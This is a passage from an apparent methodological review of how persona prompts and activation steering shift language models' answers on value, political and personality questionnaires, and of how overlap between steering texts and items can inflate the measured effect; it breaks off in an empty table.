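The personas in the *Inertia* study contain even less about values. Lee and colleagues drew eleven attributes at random, such as age, sex, income, education, occupation, religion and country. They then had seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, answer PVQ-57 and the moral foundations items using 200 of the resulting personas.

The answers moved little. On average, about 60 percent fell on a single one of the six options, and in some cases more than 95 percent did. Answers were more concentrated for care and fairness, where around 90 percent fell on two options, than for loyalty, authority and purity, where the two most common options accounted for 62 to 68 percent. Lee and colleagues call this tendency "inertia" and argue that prompting appears insufficient for steering models on ethically sensitive topics.

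That conclusion is too strong for these prompts. Knowing that someone is a married 45-year-old clerk doesn't help much in predicting whether they would call cruelty wrong, so it may be sensible for a model to give the same answer for a divorced farmer. Random selection also produces odd combinations, such as a 33-year-old farm owner, born in Macao and living in Italy, with the highest income level and no schooling beyond early childhood. It is hard to say what values such a person should have, and therefore which answer would follow the prompt.

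Some of the other evidence for inertia would look the same in a very steerable model. Lee and colleagues found correlations of about 0.99 between the results from three different sets of 200 personas. A model that followed every persona exactly would also give nearly identical averages for each set of 200 random personas, just as two large random samples of people give similar averages. Lee and colleagues also found that the order of the values stayed much the same with and without personas, but this could happen in a steerable model too, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average.

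When the researchers separated the attributes, religion had a large effect on tradition. Across three models, the average tradition score was 2.48 for people without a religion and 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Religion had only a small effect on universalism, the Schwartz value closest to care and fairness. Sex had almost no effect on any value.

Even this result has a little overlap, because one of the three tradition items on PVQ-57 mentions the customs of a religion. But that item can't account for the whole difference. If its score rose from the bottom of the scale to the top and the other two didn't change, the mean would rise by 1.67 points, less than the observed 1.84. So the models must have changed their answer to at least one tradition item that doesn't mention religion. Lee and colleagues warn that the models may be applying a stereotype about religious people, which would still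 be an inference, though a crude one.

Uninformative prompts seem to explain most of the inertia better than a general resistance to steering does. The political labels were only a few words long, but they gave some information about the person's views and moved large models by several points. Care and fairness may be an exception, because developers train models to avoid harm and treat people fairly, and this training could hold those answers in place. Testing this would require giving the model a persona who explicitly doesn't care about harm and comparing the effect with that of a persona who doesn't care about tradition.

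### When the answer format changes the answer

All of the Political Compass shifts above come from models that had to choose one of four answers. Ten of the 12 earlier studies reviewed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) also forced a choice. When the paper tested ten models without forcing a choice, none gave a valid answer to more than about three quarters of the propositions, and four never gave one. The models usually replied that they had no opinions, and often gave arguments for both sides.

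Röttger and colleagues then asked two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to give their opinions in free text, such as a blog post. They still told the models to take a clear stance, and used GPT-4 to classify each text as agreeing or disagreeing. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral 7B did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged them to agree.

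Small changes to the question also shifted scores. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" a proposition, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its score 2.4 points to the left and 1.7 points toward authoritarianism. Some of the shifts that the left-libertarian label produced were smaller.

These models had no steering prompt, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a steering gain would also appear in free text. A model's general tendency to agree would affect its score both before and after steering, so subtracting one score from the other would cancel much of the effect. The effect would not cancel out if the steering prompt itself changed how inclined the model was to agree.

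The models in that experiment are now old, but newer ones are also sensitive to wording. Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) reworded the instruction in three ways and found that the average position moved by between 0.29 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.57 for Mistral 7B. For Llama 3.1 70B, reordering the answer options moved it by only 0.09 points, but rewording the instruction moved it by 0.73. That 0.73-point shift is small compared with the 7-point shift from the right-authoritarian label, but large compared with many of the differences between biographies.

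Bernardelle and colleagues kept the forced choice because free text would have been too expensive for more than 260 million answers. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) does use free text. It replaces the Political Compass with questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs, varies the prompts, and uses software to detect the stance of each answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how models mimic ideology, collects both ratings and free text, because models may tend to agree with any statement on an agree–disagree scale.

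## What can a high score mean when prompt and items overlap?

Suppose a steering prompt describes someone who cares about protecting nature, and the model then answers 6 to all three nature items on PVQ-57. The model may have matched the items to the prompt (the matching account), inferred how such a person would answer (the inference account), or acquired from the prompt a concern for nature that would also affect its other work (the disposition account). The score alone is not enough to tell which account explains the steering gain.

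### Matching, inference and disposition

On the matching account, the model compares each item with the prompt and gives a high rating when the two agree. In the crude version, it compares words, and the power items share few words with the prompt. In a stronger version, it compares meanings. It could connect "be wealthy" with control over resources, notice when an item contradicts the prompt, and answer much of a questionnaire well using only the two texts and its knowledge of the language. The best argument for this account is that every language model can do this, so a researcher who claims that something more happened should have to show that matching isn't enough to explain the score.

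On the inference account, the model also uses what it has learned about people. For example, if the prompt mentions nature and an item is about owning expensive things, the model predicts that a nature lover would care less than average about them. The best evidence for this account is that the business biographies changed answers about land. A novelist can likewise fill in a questionnaire for a character without sharing any of the character's views.

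On the disposition account, the prompt creates a tendency that also guides the model in other tasks, including ones that never mention values. When someone asks for help planning a holiday, for example, the model might suggest the train. This is plausible because the prompt stays in the model's context, so it can still influence the model after the questionnaire ends. The account requires only that the model's choices change consistently, not that the model has feelings or convictions.

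A single score can have more than one source. The model might match one item about nature to the prompt and infer the answer to another, so it is often useful to ask how much of the gain comes from matching and how much from inference.

### What each account predicts

The table separates the two versions of matching. A reversed item describes someone who lacks the value, such as "She doesn't care what happens to nature", so a model that follows the prompt should give it a low rating.

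| Observation | Matching words | Matching meanings | Inference | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items that repeat the prompt | Ratings rise | Ratings rise | Ratings rise | Ratings rise |
| The same items reworded | Little change | Ratings rise | Ratings rise | Ratings rise |
| Reversed items | Ratings rise by mistake | Ratings fall | Ratings fall | Ratings fall |
| Neighbouring values that the prompt doesn't name | Little change | Rise if similar in meaning to the prompt | Rise if they go together in people | Same as inference |
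| Opposite values that the prompt doesn't name | Little change | Fall only if the items conflict with the prompt's meaning | Fall | Fall |
| Another instrument | Changes on items with shared words | Changes on items with related meanings | Changes wherever the model can work out the person's answer | Changes wherever the tendency is relevant |
| A task with no questionnaire | Little change | Changes only if the task closely resembles the prompt | Changes if the model treats the task as one for the described person | Changes even if nothing in the task recalls the description |

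Repeated items are useless for choosing between the accounts, but reworded and reversed items are cheap to write and can rule out word matching.

It is harder to tell whether a model is matching meanings or making inferences, and we can't tell from the smooth curve that Rozen and colleagues found. A better test would use pairs of items that have little meaning in common but whose answers correlate in people.

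### Why inference and disposition are hard to separate

No questionnaire result can show whether the model inferred an answer or acquired a tendency. A model that can predict what a nature lover would say can correctly answer reworded items, reversed items and a new questionnaire, and a model with a real tendency toward protecting nature would give the same answers. A longer or better questionnaire doesn't solve this, because answering any item still means describing someone.

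A task with no questionnaire helps mainly when the prompt doesn't change the model's choices in it. If the prompt changes only the ratings, a general disposition is unlikely. If the choices change too, the model may have a general disposition, or it may have worked out what the described person would choose. In the donation experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, the model was playing a person throughout, so it could have estimated what someone willing to die for their country would give to charity.

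Questionnaire answers can change while choices don't. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied four small open models. In their main experiments, they steered the models by turning texts into numerical directions and adding these to the models' internal activity, rather than by prompting. They applied the same intervention during a questionnaire and during a task. Directions built from descriptions of a risk-taking person usually changed the questionnaire answers, but they had no more effect than random directions in two tasks where the model pursues a reward at the risk of losing it. The researchers report that the methods ranked similarly when they used prompts.

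Personas may show a related pattern. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which personas explained a sizeable share of the variation in models' survey answers but had only a limited effect on how models labelled other people's texts. This is consistent with personas mainly changing how models describe themselves, but a persona's age or job may also be irrelevant to most labelling tasks.

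The distinction matters to a user when the model doesn't connect a task with the description of the person, or doesn't act on what that person would choose. For example, a model steered toward privacy might rate every privacy item highly and then write a program that stores customers' addresses where anyone can read them.

### Older names for the problem

Long before language models, psychologists met versions of this problem, including criterion contamination, in which a predictor contains part of the outcome it should predict. If a stress questionnaire asks about sleep, its score will predict insomnia partly because respondents have already reported how they sleep. A steering prompt that contains a questionnaire item has the same fault, because the researcher has put part of the outcome into the cause.

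A second is common-method variance, which is variation in scores that comes from how researchers measure something rather than from the thing itself. *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003) reviews its sources and possible remedies. For example, people who tend to agree with statements will score highly on two agree–disagree questionnaires, and the scores will correlate even if the subjects are unrelated. A second questionnaire with the same rating scale is therefore a weaker test of steering than it appears, because a prompt that made the model more likely to agree with statements would raise both scores.

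Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a description and a questionnaire item could also share features inside the model, even without shared wording. They compare this to common-method variance. Removing every repeated word would therefore not rule out overlap between the prompt and the items.

The third possible explanation for a high score is demand characteristics. The psychologist Martin Orne used this term in 1962 for cues that reveal what result an experimenter expects, which participants may then help to produce. A questionnaire about values gives a strong cue of this kind, and a prompt such as "Answer as a person that is" turns the cue into an instruction. The model responds correctly when it follows that instruction, but it is a problem if a researcher then presents the answers as unprompted.

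### Predicting survey answers from the wording

The closest precedent is the semantic theory of survey response, which holds that answers to different items correlate largely because the items overlap in meaning. Someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will almost certainly rate "Tomorrow is Tuesday" the same way. Under the theory, "I like to work here" and "I do not want to quit this job" are also linked by meaning, but less closely.

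Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, tested this on questionnaires about leadership and work. They measured the similarity of every pair of items with two kinds of software, neither of which uses anyone's survey answers. One kind learns which words occur in similar contexts from newspapers and other large collections of text. It rates "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" at 0.80, where the maximum is 1, although the sentences share no content words. The other kind looks up relations between words in WordNet. The researchers then used regression to test how well these similarity scores could explain the variation in correlations between items in real survey answers.

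| Respondents | Subject of the questionnaires | Explained by similarity | Explained after adding scale membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,649 people at a financial company | Leadership | 79% | 86% |
| 255 people at a government research agency | Leadership, motivation and work outcomes | 53% | 68% |
| 981 people in the Norwegian armed forces | Several leadership theories, commitment and work outcomes | 47% | 87% |
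| 5,332 business students | Personality | 0.4% | Not reported |

The answers were in Norwegian and the software analysed English items, so the result can't depend on particular words. This makes the stronger version of the matching account, which is based on meaning, more credible than the crude one based on shared words.

The highest figures need some caution because the regression behind them also used scale membership, meaning which items the questionnaire's designers grouped together. Researchers have this information before the survey begins, but the software didn't find it in the wording. The regression then reproduced the average correlation between each pair of scales exactly, which is no extra evidence because a regression with a separate term for each pair does so automatically.

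The researchers also had to supply the direction of some relationships themselves, because their software rated "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar. In the first sample, 264 of the 990 pairs of items had negative correlations, and the researchers identified 255 of them by using leadership theory to decide which scales should conflict. The same problem could affect anyone who measures overlap between a steering prompt and a questionnaire, since the software may give a reversed item a high similarity score even though it contradicts the prompt.

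### From correlations to a steered model's scores

The theory explains how answers relate to each other, while a steering gain is a change in their level. If one person answers 1 and 2 to a pair of questions and another answers 6 and 7, they have opposite attitudes, but the gap between each person's two answers is the same. *Measuring the menu, not the food* (Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon, 2024), a review of a decade of such research, accepts that semantics can't predict which level a respondent will start from.

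But once a person's first few answers are known, the wording of the items can help predict the rest. In *Respondent Robotics*, Arnulf, Larsen and Martinsen (2018) computed individual people's answers from the similarity of the items. According to BI Norwegian Business School's *What do surveys actually reveal* (2018), the first three answers were enough to guess the next 43 quite accurately. In the 2024 review, four or five answers predicted the next 40.

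A steering prompt provides much the same information as those first answers. It specifies that one concern is very important to someone, and the model can then rate related items by their similarity in meaning. A program with no attitudes could produce a steering gain this way. These studies show that the mechanism is possible, but not how much of a model's gain it explains, because none of them tested steering and none of the four samples from 2014 answered a value questionnaire.

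### Replies to the semantic theory

The personality test is the obvious exception. Arnulf and colleagues expected this, because designers of personality tests sometimes choose items that aren't near-synonyms. Better software may now predict the correlations between such items more accurately from their wording. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus 249 pairs of items from a different personality inventory. Both models predicted the correlations better than most laypeople and most academic experts. A specialised program also did well, but its developers had trained it on human personality data, so its success doesn't show what wording alone can predict.

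This result supports the inference account as much as the semantic theory. One of Schoenegger and colleagues' example pairs is "I seek to influence others" and "I enjoy interactions less than others". The sentences are about related subjects, but the correlation between them depends on what people are like. A general model could have learned it from descriptions of people or from psychology papers. Pairs like this are good candidates for testing whether a steered model does more than compare meanings.

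Another reply is that language reflects real behaviour. *SEMbeddings*, a paper on using language models to check questionnaires before collecting data, argues that words for traits resemble each other partly because the traits occur together. "Anxious" and "nervous" appear in similar sentences because anxious people are often nervous. If so, a correlation that can be predicted from the wording may still be a fact about people. The paper adds that text can't directly reveal other causes of a correlation, such as genes or social circumstances.

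This is a reasonable defence of surveys of people, but it doesn't automatically apply to a steered model. The language reflects the behaviour of the people who used it, and the researcher is trying to find out whether the model's own behaviour follows the same pattern.

### When is the result circular?

The charge of circularity is that the researcher gives the model a description, asks whether it agrees with that description, and reports the agreement as a discovery. Whether the charge is fair depends on what the researcher claims.

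When the prompt repeats the questionnaire items, a high score is weak evidence that the model has adopted the values. Evidence favours one explanation over another only when the first makes the observation more likely. Suppose a model that only matches text would answer 6 to a repeated item 95 percent of the time, and a model with a real disposition would do so 97 percent of the time. Seeing a 6 should hardly change anyone's opinion about which explanation is right. A low rating would be more informative, because a model that rejects a sentence from its own prompt has not followed the prompt, whichever explanation is right.

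The complaint is weaker if the score is only a manipulation check, which tests whether an experimental treatment took effect. A psychologist who shows people a sad film to study how sadness affects spending may first ask them how sad they feel. The question asks about exactly what the film was meant to change, but this does no harm because the finding is about spending. Similarly, a researcher can use overlapping items to confirm that a model has processed the steering prompt, then study something else. This defence fails when the check becomes the main result. Passing the check also doesn't show that the prompt was strong enough to affect the later task, because the model may pass just by matching the items to the prompt, which may not be enough for the task.

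Some researchers have the more practical aim of making a model follow the values a user states. If a user says that family traditions matter greatly to her, a model that gives a low rating to a paraphrase of that statement has failed at this. Matching meanings is part of the task, so a high score on overlapping items is necessary for success, but it is not sufficient. When the user wants wedding advice that takes her family into account, a model that rates the paraphrase highly can still give her the same advice it gives everyone.

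### Must a valid item resemble its value?

A defender of overlapping items can object that an item is valid because it resembles the definition of the value it measures. An item about power has to concern something like wealth, status or control. If a researcher removes everything that resembles the definition and the steering gain falls, the only reason may be that the remaining items measure the value poorly.

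The objection is right that it would be incoherent to demand no overlap in meaning, since the prompt and the items are supposed to concern the same value. But it doesn't justify repeated wording, and the power items on PVQ-57 mostly don't repeat the prompt's wording.

Another problem with the objection is that people and steered models answer under different conditions. An item's resemblance to the value's definition helps the researcher choose a relevant question. It doesn't give a person the answer, because someone responding to a portrait about wealth has usually not just read a description of how much they should value it. A steered model gets that description immediately before the question, so the prompt supplies the answer. The fault therefore lies in the combination of prompt and item, and the same item may work well for scoring a different prompt.

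Liu (2026), in *What are we really measuring?*, reaches a similar compromise for human questionnaires. He argues that items necessarily overlap in meaning and that this doesn't make a scale invalid. A scale becomes a concern when it supports no predictions beyond those that follow from its wording. Liu's example is a questionnaire on avoiding unpleasant emotions, whose scores correlate strongly with other self-reports of distress and only modestly with avoidance in behaviour. He uses the argument to promote his own measurement framework, but the criterion doesn't depend on it. Applied to steering, the criterion would require the score to predict something that doesn't already follow from the wording of the prompt.

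Low overlap with the prompt doesn't make items valid either. *Statistics is not measurement* argues that designing rating scales with language algorithms can't establish that the ratings trace back to the thing of interest. If software selects items because they are unlike the prompt, separate evidence is still needed that they measure the value.

### A formula for retention

If some overlap is unavoidable, researchers can compare items that have more of it with items that have less. Retention is the share of the steering gain that remains on the low-overlap items:

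Retention = gain on low-overlap items ÷ gain on overlapping items

Retention is the gain on low-overlap items divided by the gain on overlapping items, for the same value and the same prompt. If a prompt raises the overlapping items by 2 points and the low-overlap items by 1.2, retention is 0.6. Attributing the other 40 percent of the gain to matching between the prompt and the items requires several assumptions.

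The two sets of items must be equally sensitive to a real change in the value. If the low-overlap items are vaguer, their ratings will rise less even in a model that does no matching, so retention will be too low.

Both sets of items must also have room to rise. Suppose the overlapping items start at 5 and the low-overlap items at 4, and the prompt moves all of them to 6, the top of the scale. The overlapping items gain 1 point and the low-overlap items gain 2, so retention is 2, which makes no sense as a share. Retention is too high when a ceiling limits the overlapping items and too low when it limits the low-overlap items.

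Both sets of items must use the same response format, because a one-point rise means something different on a four-point scale than on a six-point scale. Even then, a general rise in ratings can distort the result. If the prompt raises every rating by 0.3 points, a gain of 1.5 on the overlapping items and 0.3 on the others gives a retention of 0.2. Subtracting the general rise leaves gains of 1.2 and 0, so retention is 0.

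If these assumptions hold, a retention near 0 is good evidence for matching. The meaning of a retention near 1 depends on which kind of overlap the researcher removed. If the items differ from the prompt only in wording, a value near 1 is evidence against word matching but not against the matching of meanings. It also can't distinguish inference from disposition, because both predict it. The ratio is unstable when the gain on the overlapping items is small, because dividing by a number near zero magnifies every error.

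Kocielnik and colleagues calculate retention differently. They keep the questionnaire or task the same, remove suspected shortcuts from the steering direction, and measure the fraction of the original effect that remains. Similarly, a researcher could rewrite a steering prompt without the questionnaire's words and score it on the same items. This avoids assuming that two sets of items are equally sensitive, but the rewritten prompt may describe the value less well. Kocielnik and colleagues address a similar risk by also removing random components of the same size. For a prompt, a researcher could write a second version that changes as many words but keeps those that overlap with the questionnaire.

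## How is overlap measured, and how much of the effect survives its removal?

Calculating retention requires knowing which items overlap with the prompt and by how much. The risk-taking experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues is the most direct test of what remains of the effect without the overlap, though its results need some adapting before they apply to values and prompts.

### Counting shared words

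The usual measure of lexical overlap is the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = content words in both texts ÷ distinct content words in the two texts together

The index is 1 when two texts use exactly the same content words and 0 when they share none. For example, the environmental anchor from Rozen and colleagues and its matching item share four words (natural, environment, destruction and pollution) out of six distinct ones, so the index is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. If the researcher first reduces words to their stems, "protecting" and "protect" also match, and the index is 5 ÷ 5, or 1.

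The other three pairs in this table come from the steering texts and questionnaires that Kocielnik and colleagues used. The counts leave out numbers and function words such as "very" and "not".

| Steering text | Item | Jaccard, exact words | Jaccard, stems | Share of the item's stems in the steering text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution" | "protect the natural environment from destruction or pollution" | 0.67 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |
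| "extremely outgoing, energetic, sociable, and assertive" | "is outgoing, sociable" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2 of 2 |
| "invests a big share of income in a speculative, high-volatility stock" | "Investing 5% of your annual income in a very speculative stock" | 0.30 | 0.44 | 4 of 5 |
| "very composed, stress-tolerant, and slow to anger or worry" | "is emotionally stable, not easily upset" | 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 |

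The last pair is a paraphrase. Anyone who fits the first description fits the second, but the index is 0, the same as for two sentences on unrelated subjects.

In the second pair, the steering text contains the whole item, but the index is only 0.40 because the steering text has three extra words. A long prompt can therefore copy an item in full and still have a low index. For steering, the share of the item's words that appear in the prompt is often more informative, because a model answering the item needs only those words from the prompt.

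### Comparing meanings

Semantic overlap is usually the cosine between two sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that software produces for texts. For lists a and b, the formula is:

cosine = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the products. For the short lists (1, 2) and (2, 1), the products add up to 4 and each list has a length of √5, so the cosine is 4 ÷ (√5 × √5), or 0.8. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. A cosine of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a cosine near 0 means the embeddings show little relation between the texts.

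A cosine of 0.7 is hard to interpret by itself, because the scale depends on the software and sentences about the same subject tend to score fairly high. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compared the questionnaire items with their steering texts, and then with texts they had built from the items, to get a ceiling. They did this for two questionnaires. DOSPERT asks how likely someone is to do 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on a horse race. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items about personality and never mentions risk.

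| Text compared with the items | Questionnaire | Highest Jaccard index | Highest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | DOSPERT | 0.300 | 0.722 |
| Texts built from the items | DOSPERT | 0.667 | 0.859 |
| Big Five profile of a risk-taker | BFI | 0.400 | 0.717 |
| Texts built from the items | BFI | 0.400 | 0.718 |

The risk descriptions' overlap is well below its ceiling, especially in wording. The personality profile's overlap has almost reached its ceiling, and the researchers accept that an objection about overlapping content "has real force" there. The BFI ceiling is only 0.400, probably because the items are short, so any words added in the item-built texts lower the index a lot.

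Each of these figures is a maximum, the overlap between the steering text and the item that match most closely. A mean over all pairs can hide copying. If a prompt repeats one PVQ-57 item exactly and shares no words with the other 56, its mean index is 1 ÷ 57, or about 0.02, but its maximum is 1. The maximum would also be 1 if the prompt copied every item, so it doesn't show how many were copied. Reporting the closest match for each scored item avoids both problems.

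Another way to measure overlap in meaning is to test how well a program can answer questions using that overlap alone. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, compared three language models with such a program at filling in a person's missing survey answers from that person's other answers. The program turns every possible response into a sentence and chooses the one whose embedding is closest to that of a response it was given.

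In a survey about automated cars, the language models always did better than the program. In a survey about light electric vehicles, they did no better than the program when given only 20 percent of a person's answers, but two of the three models beat it when given half. The researchers note that the data from the first survey are public and the models may have been trained on them, so the second survey may be the fairer test. Running the same program on a steering prompt instead of the known answers could show how large a steering gain can come from similarity in meaning alone.

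### Steering without a prompt

Measuring overlap shows only that copying is possible. To find out how much of an effect depends on copying, Kocielnik and colleagues used activation steering, which changes a model's internal state directly.

A model represents each word or part of a word as a list of several thousand numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. To build a steering direction, the researchers typically ran the model on two opposite groups of texts, such as descriptions of a daring person and of a cautious one. They averaged the internal numbers for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They then added this direction to the model's internal numbers in the middle layers while it answered a questionnaire or performed a task. The model doesn't see the descriptions at that point, so it can't compare questionnaire items with them. However, the direction may still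 carry traces of their wording, which the experiment tries to remove.

The four models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B, all open and with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Besides the two questionnaires, each model did two tasks that psychologists use to measure risk-taking in people. In the Columbia Card Task, it chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, where most cards earn points but a few carry a large penalty. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it chooses how many times to pump a balloon, and every pump earns money until the balloon bursts.

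The researchers measured each effect as the difference in score between adding a direction and subtracting it. They calculated scores from the probabilities that the model assigned to high and low answers, which avoids the ceiling of a six-point scale. Because any disturbance can change a model's answers a little, they also tested eight random directions in each model. They counted an effect only if it went the intended way and differed from the average random effect by more than 3.5 standard deviations of the random effects.

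### Ratings moved and choices did not

The researchers compared nine ways of building a direction. Five used descriptions of a person, either a risk-taker or someone with the personality profile typical of risk-takers. Two used instructions for the task, such as "Take maximum risks." The other two used no written description and contrasted situations in which the model had chosen more cards or pumps with situations in which it had chosen fewer. The effects in this table are medians, in standard deviations of the random effects.

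| Source of the direction | Effect on self-report | Cases that counted | Effect on behaviour | Cases that counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 6.6 | 31 of 40, with the profiles | 0.7 | 0 of 40, with the profiles |
| Big Five profiles | 8.9 | Included above | 0.4 | Included above |
| Task instructions | 6.9 on BFI, 33.4 on DOSPERT | 24 of 32 | 6.2 | 11 of 16 |
| The model's own choices | 1.8 | Weak and inconsistent | 42.1 | 16 of 16 |

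A case is one method applied to one model on one questionnaire or task. Steering more strongly with the descriptions didn't close the gap between ratings and choices. At up to eight times the standard dose, their average effect on behaviour stayed between 0.0 and 1.3.

The card task is better evidence for this than the balloon task. The models put about 98 percent of their probability on valid answers in the card task but only 4 percent in the balloon task, where they rarely began their answers with a plain number. Both tasks consist of single decisions, so they can't show how a steered model would act over a longer piece of work.

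### Twelve controls for wording

The self-report effects could still come from wording, so Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve more directions to capture surface features of the tasks and questionnaires.

| Feature | Number of directions | Example of the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Large quantities | 4 | "Always turn over many cards" against "few cards" |
| Numerals | 2 | 32 and 31 against 0 and 1 |
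| Task vocabulary | 1 | Turning over 12 cards against opening 12 boxes |
| Rating format | 1 | A statement with a rating scale against ordinary prose |
| Agreement with the steering descriptions | 2 | A risk description rated 5 against the same one rated 1 |
| Agreement with the scored items | 2 | "is talkative" answered 5 against answered 1 |

The last two directions are closest to the problem with value questionnaires, because they represent only agreement with the scored items. Used alone, the direction built from BFI items raised the BFI risk-taking score by 0.56, more than any of the actual steering directions, which raised it by 0.15 to 0.44. On DOSPERT, the two item-built directions had large effects, while two sets of risk descriptions had no effect distinguishable from random steering when the researchers pooled the four models. A model can therefore score high on a questionnaire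 when it is steered only toward agreeing with the items.

Even the instruction to choose large quantities raised the BFI score, by 0.11 to 0.29. The scoring may explain this, because it could make a push toward larger digits look like a small change of personality. Sixteen of the 44 items are reversed, which should help cancel a general tendency to give high ratings, but only two of the ten openness items are reversed, and openness counts toward risk-taking. If the rating on every item shifted toward agreement by 1 point on the researchers' scale, the combined score would still rise by about 0.38.

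### Removing the wording by projection

To remove a wording control from a steering direction, the researchers subtracted the part of the steering direction that points the same way. For a steering direction v and a control direction q with a length of 1, the formula is:

cleaned v = v − (v · q)q

If v is (3, 4) and q is (1, 0), then v · q is 3, and subtracting 3 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). Adding this cleaned direction to the model no longer adds any of the control. To remove twelve controls, the researchers first convert them into perpendicular directions, so that they don't subtract the same component twice, and then remove each one.

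On self-report, the risk descriptions, the Big Five profiles and the task instructions each retained 64 to 66 percent of their effect. Agreement with items, rating format and large numbers together can therefore account for only about a third of the effect.

Much less of the task instructions' behavioural effect survived. Only 32 percent remained (margin of error 18 to 47 percent), and it no longer counted at any dose. Most of the loss came from removing the quantity controls, since removing just two of them reduced retention to 43 percent. Removing the rating format made no difference. "Always turn over many cards" also changed the number of cards more than "Take maximum risks" and its accompanying text did. Directions built from the model's own choices, by contrast, retained 74 percent.

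The 64 to 66 percent retention estimate could be too high or too low. As the researchers point out, any shortcut that the twelve controls miss stays in the steering direction and makes the estimate too high. But a direction built by answering "is talkative" with 5 instead of 1 may contain some genuine information about extraversion, and removing that direction would then make the estimate too low.

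The average also depends on how the researchers combined cases. They gave more weight to precise results and dropped cases in which the original effect was no larger than a random one. Otherwise, a few ratios with tiny denominators would have dominated the average. One set of descriptions produced values as extreme as −12.54 on DOSPERT.

The change in a direction's length after projection is poor evidence of how much of its effect survives. Kocielnik and colleagues shortened a task-instruction direction by 5 percent, and it lost 59 percent of its effect on behaviour. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) relies on the change in length for a direction that makes a model produce analogies and contains traces of the word "Imagine". Removing the problematic words shortened the direction by only 1 to 5 percent, which the paper takes as confirmation that the direction is mostly about meaning. At ordinary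 strengths, the cleaned direction did work about as well as the original.

They also argue that the direction for endorsing DOSPERT items is almost perpendicular to the direction from the risk descriptions, reporting a cosine of at most 0.036. Here too, a small shared component can carry much of an effect, so the retention figures are better evidence than this cosine.

### A shared sentence pattern

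The twelve controls include the rating format but not the sentence pattern that descriptions and items may share. Most of the risk descriptions begin "Act as if you're someone who", and every BFI item begins "I see myself as someone who". DOSPERT items are bare activities, such as "Taking a skydiving class." The shared "someone who" is form overlap, which neither the Jaccard index nor the cosine measures separately.

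One set of risk descriptions, written to match the areas that DOSPERT covers, shares more words with DOSPERT than with the BFI but changed BFI scores more. The phrase "someone who" might explain this by connecting the descriptions to the BFI's personality items. To check, the researchers removed the opening words of each description and kept the rest. If the shared phrase mattered, the effect on the BFI should have changed relative to the effect on DOSPERT. Instead, the two effects changed together, so the phrase probably wasn't the cause, and the result remains unexplained.

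### Why removing the controls from the model stops the steering

In a second version of the test, Kocielnik and colleagues subtracted the twelve controls from the model's internal state at every layer and every position in the text, then applied the original steering directions. This time, the effect on self-report disappeared. The median retention was −0.11, compared with 0.99 when they subtracted twelve random directions instead.

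This result need not contradict the 64 to 66 percent, because cleaning a steering direction tests whether the direction contains the surface features, while removing them from the model tests whether steering still has an effect without them. Several of the controls contrast a rating of 5 with a rating of 1, so they may include whatever the model uses to choose a high or low digit. Without that, neither copied wording nor a real disposition could affect the rating. The removal also changed the answers of unsteered models, which suggests that it interfered with answering in general.

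*Don't Ask* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. In a small Llama model, steering during the conversation before a question usually had almost no effect on the model's numerical self-rating. Steering only while the model read and answered the question produced 68 to 104 percent of the effect of steering throughout. The collapse therefore shows how closely a self-report effect depends on the process of producing a rating, but it doesn't show that the original effect was copying.

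### The same descriptions as prompts

Researchers who study values usually steer with prompts, and a prompt stays in the model's context while it answers. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) shows that this can matter a lot, as activation steering no longer affected the model's personality answers when the prompt described a character.

Kocielnik and colleagues therefore also used seven of their texts as ordinary prompts. The prompts had a median effect 11 times as large as that of activation steering at the standard dose. To compare the balance between choices and ratings, they calculated a behavioural share, the size of a text's effect on choices divided by the combined size of its effects on choices and ratings. A share of 0.5 means the text moved both equally.

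The task instructions had a median share of 0.51 as prompts and 0.12 with activation steering. For the descriptions of a person, the figures were 0.15 and 0.04. Prompts thus shifted the balance somewhat toward behaviour, but descriptions still changed ratings far more than choices. The methods ranked similarly in the two versions, with a correlation of 0.62 over all four models, although the correlation wasn't statistically reliable within any single model.

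The researchers didn't remove the wording controls from the prompted models in this comparison, so the 64 to 66 percent applies only to activation steering. The share for prompts could differ. A prompted model can compare each item directly with the description in its prompt, which would give matching a larger role.

### Prompted values and a model's own values

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* gives a partial view of what a prompt adds by comparing how a model expresses a value when prompted to with how it does so unprompted. The researchers collected 26,334 real user questions related to values and had the model answer them with and without a value prompt. Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the target value. The researchers then used the internal states behind these answers to build two directions for each of Schwartz's ten values, one prompted and one intrinsic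 (unprompted).

They then steered the model with each direction and scored it on the Portrait Values Questionnaire, once with the usual six options and once in free text that another model rated from 0 to 10. They also tested each direction after projecting out the other. These are the average gains for Qwen2.5-7B in English.

| Direction | Six-point ratings | Free text, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
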